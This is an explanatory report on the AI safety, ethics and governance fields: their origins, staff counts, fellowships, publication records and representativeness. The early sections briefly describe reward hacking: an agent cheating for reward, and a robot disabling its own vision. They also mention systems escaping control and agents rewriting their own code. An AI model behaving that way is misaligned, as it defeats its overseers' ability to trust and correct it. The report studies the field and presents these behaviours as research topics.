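# Who works on AI safety and governance: numbers, backgrounds, representativeness and engagement with policymakers

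## What AI safety, ethics and governance work is, and why its make-up is studied

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety, ethics and governance are three overlapping kinds of work on the harms that AI can cause. The AI safety community tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many in it worry chiefly about systems that people cannot control or that are misaligned, meaning they pursue something their makers did not intend. The AI ethics community studies the harms that AI causes now, such as bias, unfair treatment and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how firms build AI and how people use it.

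Daily work in the three fields differs a good deal. A safety researcher might build a test in which an AI agent can earn its reward by cheating, count how often it cheats, and try to train it not to. An ethics researcher might check whether a software score that helps courts decide who waits for trial in jail errs more often against Black defendants than against white ones. A governance specialist might draft a clause that requires developers to report serious accidents to a regulator, then spend weeks negotiating what counts as "serious".

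The boundaries between these areas are disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Under this definition, the researcher with the court score would be doing safety work. They grant that the definition is appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. The choice of definition can double or halve the measured size of the field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, avoided the labels "safety" and "ethics" when they surveyed 93 researchers across the whole area. Of these, 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (studying the technology together with the people and institutions around it), 25 as governance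 and 10 as normative (work on values and principles). A simple split between safety and ethics would have had no category for the sociotechnical researchers, who made up more than a quarter of the sample.

### Where the communities came from

The AI safety community began with writing on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Bostrom reasoned that a machine far more capable than people could turn out either very well or catastrophically, so the work of making it safe had to come before it was built. Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction.

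Much of the early money came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Its organisations typically rank causes by importance, tractability (whether effort can change anything) and neglectedness. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) uses interviews and documents to reconstruct how AI safety rose in that ranking. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, at first declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation around Yudkowsky, partly because few people who should have known more than he did had endorsed its mission. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a foundation led by Karnofsky and set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, reversed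 that judgement. An open letter, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a "shallow investigation" consisting of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public had helped to change Karnofsky's mind. Such talks are a weak test of whether an alarm is justified, but Karnofsky concluded that no academic field yet had the relevant expertise, and if so, there were few other people to ask. Between 2016 and 2023 the foundation directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research.

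The technical agenda dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which recast the subject as the study of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour in machine learning systems. It set out five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, yet nobody can check every item (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift, that is, to conditions unlike those in training).

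Amodei and colleagues argued that their five problems can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They also said they supported work on fairness, privacy and policy. An engineer could work on all five problems without having an opinion on human extinction, so a study that looks for safety researchers only among effective altruists will miss some of them.

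The community nonetheless kept its own habits. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, describes a group that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, similarly observes that researchers who worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses.

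AI ethics has older academic roots in law, research on biased software, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the technical branch back to data mining researchers who began to worry about bias in the 2000s. Interest widened when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in the use of machine learning for pretrial detention, and when legal scholars argued that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into the conference now called FAccT, which has published proceedings since 2018. FAccT and a second conference, AIES, are the field's main meeting places.

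Fairness research raised a question of values almost immediately. One fairness criterion requires treating similar people similarly, while others require equal acceptance rates or equal error rates across groups. Andrus and colleagues note that some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time, so whoever builds the system has to decide which bias matters most.

The two communities also explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and historical inequalities that a system reproduces, and ask whose values the objective expressed. Ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely future catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI is harming today. Researchers on the engineering side reply that people who call for "justice" or "inclusivity"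 rarely say what to change in a model. The disagreement can be overstated, since both communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research, but their members seldom write papers together.

Governance work draws on both traditions and has grown as governments have taken an interest. Britain set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to build government capacity in AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, with public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union among the new funders.

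### Why people ask who does this work

Time and money for studying AI's harms are limited, so somebody has to choose which harms to study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the tension between safety and ethics increasingly shapes which risks governments, firms and researchers put first and which they push aside. Funders also play a large part in setting these priorities. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on donors concerned with the most extreme risks, describes their giving as unusually focused on technical problems over social ones. It adds that the harms may lie wholly in the future, so donors get little useful feedback on whether a strategy works. With so little feedback, the hunches of a few people can steer the work for years, which gives more reason to ask who those people are.

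The other reason to study who does this work is that their advice has influence beyond the field. Members of the safety community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that this secures them a continuing say in the worldwide debate. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives two European examples. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, became chair of a working group on the Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) credits AI ethics research, too,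 with informing policy, establishing ethical standards and affecting where research funding goes.

These examples show that people in power listen to this group, which is enough to make its composition a fair subject of study. They don't show that the advice is bad, since a narrow group can be right, or that different people would have given different advice.

### What it would mean to represent the people AI affects

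Complaints that a field is "unrepresentative" can mean several things, and most writers on the subject start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the four views of representation that she distinguished. The formalistic view concerns how representatives get their position and how others can hold them to account. The symbolic view concerns whether the people represented accept them. Studies of AI researchers mostly concern the other two views, descriptive and substantive representation. A group represents people descriptively to the extent that it shares their traits or experiences, such as gender, country or class. It represents them substantively when it advances their interests, whatever its own traits.

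Resembling a group and acting in its interests don't always go together. A panel of AI advisers from two rich countries might press hard for the interests of farmers in a third country, while a panel with a member from every country might overlook those farmers. Pitkin thought that people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. Anne Phillips answered with several arguments for resemblance, including that members of excluded groups raise interests that everyone else has overlooked. Jane Mansbridge argued that resemblance is worth having in certain circumstances, such as when people distrust those who speak for them, or when their interests are still "uncrystallized", meaning that no one has yet put them into words. This last condition seems to hold for much of AI. A worker whose employer is about to introduce a new system may not yet know what to ask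 for, so an adviser who considers only stated preferences will miss that worker's interests.

AI researchers are an awkward case for the theory of representation, because voters did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. But political theorists have long applied the idea to unelected groups that speak and act for others, such as lobbyists and non-governmental organisations. A researcher who tells a parliament what "the public" or "humanity" needs is doing something similar, even though many researchers could fairly say that they offer expertise and represent nobody.

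The "affected populations" to be represented might be people who use AI products, workers whose jobs AI changes, or people subject to automated decisions, like the defendant in the pretrial case, who may never have used the software. They might also be people in countries that have no large AI company, who live with choices that others make. If the danger is extinction, they include everyone and, on some views, people not yet born, and no panel can resemble people who don't yet exist.

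Whether a group seems representative depends heavily on which of these it is compared with. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 91 per cent of participants lived in North America or Europe. That is unsurprising compared with the staff of the leading American AI companies, but very lopsided compared with humanity, since those two continents hold less than a fifth of the world's people. Writing about international bodies, the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer considered it infeasible to include everyone affected by a decision in the deliberations. They proposed that such bodies should be seen as representing discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, instead of individuals.

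### Reading the evidence

Two terms from survey research are needed to interpret almost every figure on this subject. The sampling frame is the list from which a study draws the people it counts or questions, so anyone not on it cannot appear in the result. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, though some studies count everyone who starts a questionnaire and others count only those who finish.

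For *Four Years of FAccT*, for example, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sought the views of people around the FAccT conference. They compiled their sampling frame from public records of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers from 2018 to 2021, and emailed 918 people, of whom 60 (6.5 per cent) answered. The frame left out authors who appeared only on rejected papers, who had some reason to be critical.

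Because the response rate was low, the survey alone cannot establish what share of the people on the list belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group. Of the 55 who answered that question, 23 (42 per cent) said yes, but the other 863 people on the list gave no answer. The true share could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent (23 of 918), if all of them would have said no, to 96.5 per cent (886 of 918), if all of them would have said yes. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how the people who did not answer would have responded, and the survey contains no evidence on that.

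Some studies cannot report a response rate. Bo and colleagues wrote to people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, searched for people who had written influential papers, and also advertised on social media, where no one can know how many people saw the invitation and did not respond. Collections of papers also have a sampling frame, meaning the set of sources they draw from. Roytburg and Miller included only work in conference proceedings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much new safety research comes out as preprints and blog posts without peer review.

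| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Head counts | Rough size and growth of the field | People whose employer or job title does not mention AI safety, ethics or governance |
| Publication records | Disciplines, countries, who writes with whom | Blog posts, internal company research, policy memos |
| Surveys | Traits and opinions that no public record holds | People outside the sampling frame, and people who did not reply |
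| Membership lists of official bodies | Who holds a formal seat | Informal influence, and who does the drafting |
| Experiments | Cause and effect under controlled conditions | Whether the effect holds in real AI research or policy |
| Arguments | Which considerations bear on a choice | How often, and how strongly, each one applies in practice |
| Case reports | How a particular episode unfolded | What would have happened otherwise, and failures that nobody wrote up |

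## Counting organisations and staff: how large the field is

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI safety. Safety researchers need no licence, and a job title such as "research engineer" may not show that someone works on safety, so anyone who wants to count them has to compile a list first. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the field at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025. The later figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who compiled counts in 2022 and September 2025.

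McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each work 20 hours a week make one FTE. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and gave bias and the safety of self-driving cars as examples of what this left out. His count therefore excludes most of the AI ethics community.

### How the 2025 count works

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and sorted them into technical and non-technical (policy, governance, advocacy and similar work). He estimated the number of safety staff at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and the names on its published work. For broad institutes, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. He described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

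The technical list totals 645 FTEs at 70 organisations, or 620 at 68 after he removed those that had closed. The non-technical list totals 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, which brings the combined total to roughly 1,100 people. Another version of the same count has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, which also rounds to 1,100. His 2022 estimate was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

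More than half of the technical entries have five FTEs or fewer, and a few large ones account for much of the total. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50 FTEs on the technical list and another 25 on the non-technical one. The non-technical list also goes beyond the boundary that McAleese set in 2022. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 FTEs each and work largely on present harms.

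He also fitted curves to the yearly totals since 2010. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with organisations growing by 24 per cent a year and staff by 21 per cent. A straight line suited the non-technical data, although growth there seems to have sped up around 2023.

### How fast the field is growing

The fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year is lower than McAleese's own two totals imply. Growing from 300 technical FTEs to 620 in three years requires about 27 per cent a year (the cube root of 620/300 is 1.27). The different periods could partly explain the gap, since the fit covers fifteen years and the comparison only three, but McAleese had also revised the earlier years upwards.

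McAleese did so partly because he had found organisations he missed in 2022, and partly because he had changed how he estimated staff numbers for past years. In the 2022 model, a group founded in 2015 that has ten staff today grows steadily from about one to ten, whereas in the 2025 model it has ten staff every year. The 2025 model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded, which is the same number McAleese gives it for 2025. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought the model's total for that year, about 50, was too high and guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed.

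With the newer method, the curve rises only when someone founds an organisation, not when an existing one hires. The entries on the technical list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 FTEs, and growth from 400 to 620 works out at 16 per cent a year. McAleese's data can therefore support annual growth rates of 16, 21 or 27 per cent, depending on the period and on the staff numbers assumed for years without a count.

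Comparisons over a longer period are even less reliable. 80,000 Hours describes growth of 3,000 per cent between 2017 and 2025, but it compares McAleese's 2025 count with a separate 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd. The organisations on McAleese's two lists that existed in 2017 have about 220 FTEs at today's staffing, and using that figure as the 2017 baseline would make the growth fivefold instead of thirtyfold. Fivefold must be too low, since most of those organisations were smaller in 2017, but thirtyfold is probably too high because later searches kept finding groups that earlier counts had missed.

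The non-technical count rose from 100 to 489, or about 70 per cent a year, but part of that rise depends on who qualifies. In 2022 a critic cut McAleese's non-technical list from 93 to about 55, mostly by reducing the numbers for institutes that also do a lot of work outside AI safety, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. McAleese counted 10 of that centre's researchers, where the critic would have counted a few, and in 2025 McAleese counted 20. Separate evidence of fast growth comes from Google Scholar, where the number of researchers who label themselves with "AI governance" went from 45 to more than 300 over the same three years, though people can add a fashionable label to work they were already doing.

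### What a few corrections do to the total

Readers of the 2025 count soon found both overcounts and undercounts. The technical list includes Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put its technical safety staff at about 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge judged that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks in question, which would lower the non-technical total by about 19.

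Corrections of this size roughly cancel out, but estimates for the AI companies differ much more. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85 at the three companies with the most capable models. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimated that the people responsible for safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

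Two estimates of OpenAI's safety staff, made within about six months of each other, were 15 and 200. The company is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in between. McAleese said he was counting teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The larger number presumably includes people who test products before release or deal with misuse, though Mentat complains that the tally comes with no definition of safety work.

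The table applies the corrections to the technical list one after another.

| Adjustment | Change in FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figure for active organisations | – | 620 |
| Delete the smaller Apart Research entry | −10 | 610 |
| Raise the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 10 to 18 | +8 | 618 |
| Replace 85 at three companies with Olson's 373 at four | +288 | 906 |

Deleting the larger Apart Research entry instead would bring the last figure to 876. Either way, the judgement about which company staff do safety work adds more than 40 per cent to the technical field, a far larger effect than anything else in the table.

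Another reader extrapolated from McAleese's past revisions. Each time McAleese revisited his figures for earlier years, he raised them as he noticed people he had missed. If that pattern continues, the reader calculated, the technical field is 50 to 100 per cent larger than the present count, or between 930 and 1,240 people. Some of the upward revision came from the new assumption about past staffing rather than from newly discovered people, which weakens the argument. Still, the lower end of the range is close to the result of the company correction.

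### Wider definitions

The researcher from Berkeley raised the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, when many people work on AI safety elsewhere. McAleese accepted this and described his total as a proxy for the size of the field. An academic who works full-time on safety in an ordinary computer science department may not appear on the list. Someone who splits the week between testing language models on standard benchmarks and developing ways to align them will not appear either.

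The only obvious Chinese entry on the technical list is a group at Peking University with 10 FTEs. The same researcher pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. He also mentioned university centres for "responsible AI", such as one at Carnegie Mellon. Whether these belong on the list depends on the definition of AI safety, which is disputed.

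80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* says 1,100 may be an undercount because the figure covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but gives no breakdown of the others. 80,000 Hours was more explicit about its uncertainty in an earlier estimate, which put about 400 people in direct work, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000, and roughly 800 more in complementary roles.

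There are two reasons to take the larger figure seriously. First, it weakens 80,000 Hours' own argument that people should go into AI safety because the field is neglected. Second, BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports in its fieldbuilding guide that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have to be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal larger or "AI safety role" covers more jobs than McAleese's lists do, and both would support "a few thousand".

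AI safety is a small field on any of these estimates, so the choice between them matters little for judging whether it is neglected. For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. The choice matters more for describing who works in the field. McAleese's lists disproportionately omit company employees, academics without a safety label and researchers in China, so a profile based on them would underrepresent all three groups.

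### How people get in

People usually enter safety research through a fellowship, typically a few months of training in which an established researcher supervises a newcomer's project. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, expect about 2,000 people to train as research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 as fellows of other kinds. Another estimate, from spring 2026, is that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish during the year.

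These numbers are surprisingly large next to a field of 1,100. If four in five of Kairos and Constellation's 2,300 fellows stayed, the field would gain more than 1,800 people in 2026 alone, whereas McAleese's technical list grew by roughly 70 to 110 FTEs a year between 2022 and 2025. Some of the programmes are part-time, some people go through more than one, and many graduates may not find jobs. The count of existing staff may also be too low.

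Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a selection process. MATS, one of the largest safety fellowships, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Language models then graded their applications against set criteria. For empirical research, the most popular track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Of the 1,991 applicants, 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them.

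Nearly two thirds of the applicants had dropped out before a mentor considered them. Of those who chose the empirical track, 6.4 per cent received offers, compared with 3.8 per cent of those who chose policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap.

A fellowship that accepts 5% or fewer of its applicants may be rejecting many capable people. Even good methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and chance plays a part when there are thousands of forms to read. Acceptance rates also don't measure how many people want to enter the field, because the same person can apply many times. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), an analysis of rejection letters from 20 organisations, found that almost all of them encouraged the applicant to try again. Anyone who takes this advice will be counted in the statistics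 of several programmes and several years. Some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't fully explain the low rates.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that could lead straight to a job. About 80 per cent of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Around 4.5 per cent, or some 30 people, had jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies. This group matters to critics who suspect that the fellowships train staff for the companies whose products raise the safety concerns.

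Clay calls the 80 per cent figure directional. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged each case by eye, with help from AI tools. He also drew the profiles from LinkedIn, so they cover only people who mention their fellowship there. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it than people applying for safety jobs, which probably pushes the figure up. MATS found a similar share among its own alumni, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and several readers were surprised that the average fellowship could match it. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship.

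Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. For 72 of them, the other fellowship came afterwards, although none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more senior than the rest. Adding up the graduates of every programme therefore counts a fair number of people more than once.

Some programmes recruit for a single employer. Anthropic reports that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort of its safety fellowship later joined the company full-time.

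### Where staff are short

With so many trainees, the field is now short of people who could supervise them. MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At that ratio, 2,000 research fellows would need nearly 1,700 mentor places a year, more than twice the number of technical FTEs that McAleese counted. Mentoring is part-time and one mentor can serve several programmes, so filling those places isn't impossible, but the figure shows why senior researchers are in such demand. Employers without senior researchers can't supervise beginners, so they look for recruits who can work alone from the first day. Research managers, who keep other people's projects on course without necessarily being outstanding researchers, are especially hard to find.

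Information security is another gap. In one analysis of a large job board for the field, nearly half of the vacancies at AI companies called for security skills, yet very few fellowships teach them.

In governance, the limited evidence suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and the policy process. The pool of candidates is smaller still because people usually have to live in or near Washington to work on American policy and in Brussels to work on European policy, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. The most thorough public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023, so claims about governance rest on less evidence than claims about research.

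Organisations also struggle to hire the people who keep them running. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of the policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a vacancy for someone to help run the fellowship attracted only a few qualified candidates. For senior posts of this kind, employers tend to find either young people committed to the cause or experienced managers without that commitment.

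Grantmakers may be the most influential group in the field, although they are the smallest. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). According to 80,000 Hours, when the foundation surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the main reasons they had chosen their path. The foundation funds many such projects, so it had an interest in the answer, but the result fits the fellowship figures, in which a modest number of programmes and their funders have a large say in who joins.

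There is less evidence of a shortage of leaders and founders. People in the field often say there is one, and a few organisations have looked for a director for a long time, but nobody seems to have collected figures. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) nevertheless announced a new track for founders and field-builders and a move to three cohorts a year.

### People and machines

Staff counts are a good estimate of how much work a field can do only if one person's year of work stays roughly comparable with another's. AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision, are making it less comparable. 80,000 Hours cites a senior Google engineer who reported that Anthropic's coding agent took one hour to produce a prototype of a system her team had spent a year exploring. A prototype is far from a finished system, and coding is only part of research. But a safety team of five with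 plenty of agents may now get through more experiments than a team of fifteen did in 2022, though it would be a third of the size in both McAleese's and Olson's counts.

Budgets already partly reflect this. MATS gives each fellow in its autumn 2026 cohort a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. Some of the computing money pays for running the models under study rather than agents that do a researcher's work, so it can't simply be converted into extra staff. As agents take over tasks that once went to beginners, employers also seem to be shifting towards senior researchers who can choose a good question and notice when an answer is wrong.

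## What publication records show about disciplines, countries and divisions

Papers list their authors' names and employers, so publication records can reveal people missing from staff lists, such as academics in ordinary computer science departments.

There seem to be many such academics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 papers, with NeurIPS still to come). The analysts also searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, but only 150 of the 954 they could check from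 2026. Even allowing for the affiliations they estimate they missed, about a tenth, more than four in five of the newest papers come from people with no visible tie to the kind of organisation that McAleese counted. Some of these people may write only one safety paper while the subject is fashionable, so the number of papers does not show how many people work on safety full-time.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project, searches much more widely. It trained a classifier to find English-language articles on AI safety in a collection that covers all the sciences. Its definition of safety includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so its counts include a good deal of AI ethics. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 such articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put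 safety at about 2 per cent of AI research.

ETO's newest data, for 2019 to 2024, imply that about 3 per cent of AI research articles concern safety. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation and gives their share as 21 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. The rise from 2 to 3 per cent may not be real, because ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the project had expanded its classification of research fields in the meantime. Under the narrower LessWrong definition, safety made up 1.9 per cent of the papers at the three conferences over the same six years. Most of the growth came at the end of that period and after it, so an average over several years understates how much safety research people publish now.

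### What the papers are about

Publication records contain little information about what researchers trained in, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the disciplinary make-up of the two communities as an open question. Paper topics give some indication of their disciplines. Of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on training methods for alignment, the two largest subfields. Only 26 concerned policy and governance. The choice of conferences accounts for much of this difference, because a lawyer is unlikely to submit a paper on liability to a machine learning conference.

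For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two multidisciplinary databases and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. Their search ended in November 2023 and produced 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents rewriting their own code, and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that safety research continues older engineering work on control, reliability and security, and that treating it as a project about existential risk may put off people who would otherwise contribute.

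The search method made this result more likely. The search terms included "robust", which engineers use for ordinary reliability, although the reviewers dropped papers that showed no concern for safe AI. They also left out the web forums where people who worry about existential risk publish much of their work. The review is good evidence that safety research covers more than extinction, but it isn't proof of what motivates the people who call themselves the AI safety community.

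### Where the authors work

The United States leads in safety research but not in AI research as a whole. In the 2019 to 2024 data, 21 per cent of safety articles had an author at an American organisation and 12 per cent had one at a Chinese organisation. Germany followed with 5 per cent, then Britain and India with 4 per cent each. For all AI research, China's share was 25 per cent and America's 14 per cent. Safety made up about 4.5 per cent of American AI articles and 1.5 per cent of Chinese ones. Both counts omit articles published only in Chinese, so the 1.5 per cent figure would be too low if safety researchers in China were more likely than other AI researchers there to publish in Chinese.

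China contributes far more than McAleese's technical list suggests, as that list has only one obvious Chinese entry. By ETO's much broader definition, Tsinghua University in Beijing published 588 safety articles in six years, second to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and ranked first for highly cited articles. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were among the ten companies that published the most. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 365 per cent in China and 66 per cent in the United States.

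These shares aren't comparable with earlier ones. For 2018 to 2023, ETO put the American share at 30 per cent, or about 13,500 articles. American output was growing, so the count for 2019 to 2024 should have been higher, but it is 11,829. The fall must come mostly from changes in the data, and ETO says it has improved its records of where authors work.

All these figures use the country of the author's employer, so they don't show where people grew up. An Indian researcher at Stanford, for example, counts toward the United States. An article whose authors have employers in several countries counts for each of those countries. Articles with no recorded country lower every country's share.

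### Whose lives the research describes

A paper's authors and the people it studies can come from different countries. Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the narrow set of societies from which most research participants come. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, applied the term to the FAccT conference. They examined 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that used data about people whose countries they could identify. Of these, 108 (84 per cent) covered only people in Western countries, 9 covered only people elsewhere, and 11 covered both. Sixty-three per cent of the 128 covered only Americans. At CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, 76 per cent of comparable papers covered only people in Western countries.

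Most of these "participants" were people whose records were in existing datasets. Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on such datasets, and three were used repeatedly: one on American incomes (23 papers), one of German credit records (13), and the records behind the court risk score that ProPublica had investigated (21). Septiandri and colleagues counted the people in a dataset once for every paper that used it, which is partly why Americans made up 93.6 per cent of all participants. Participants were slightly less Western in papers whose authors had collected their own data, but the difference could be due to chance.

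The 128 papers had authors working in 20 countries, 13 of them Western. These figures count countries rather than people, so they can't be compared with the 84 per cent. Septiandri and colleagues found no clear link between how many countries a paper's authors worked in and how educated, rich or democratic the participants' countries were. Only 32 papers had authors in more than one country, too few to rule out a link. If there is no link, a conference could recruit authors from every continent and still publish studies of Americans, because researchers everywhere download the same datasets.

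*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* examined whether papers consider the people whom AI harms, which is closer to substantive than to descriptive representation. Its seven authors read 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021. Forty per cent mentioned no effect of algorithms on any individual or group, and another 31 per cent mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Among papers that made unequal harm their main subject, 89 per cent named the group concerned, usually by race or gender, compared with 37 per cent of those that raised it in passing. The share that mentioned no effects fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021.

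The paper is particularly critical of work that reused the court-score records, because many researchers tried to make predictions of reoffending fairer without asking why the police arrest some groups more often. The paper openly favours research that examines such power relations, and a reader who thinks a mathematical treatment of fairness is useful in itself will be less troubled by the percentages. Pairs of annotators agreed closely on the coding, so that reader would be disagreeing with the standard rather than with how the annotators applied it.

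Both studies describe the field before chatbots changed what it researches. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers up to July 2025. In these, methods that involve affected people in research or design appear in ethics papers but hardly ever in safety papers.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety, including FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. That left almost 12,000 papers, many of them irrelevant, so they used a language model to select those mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. The final set had 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

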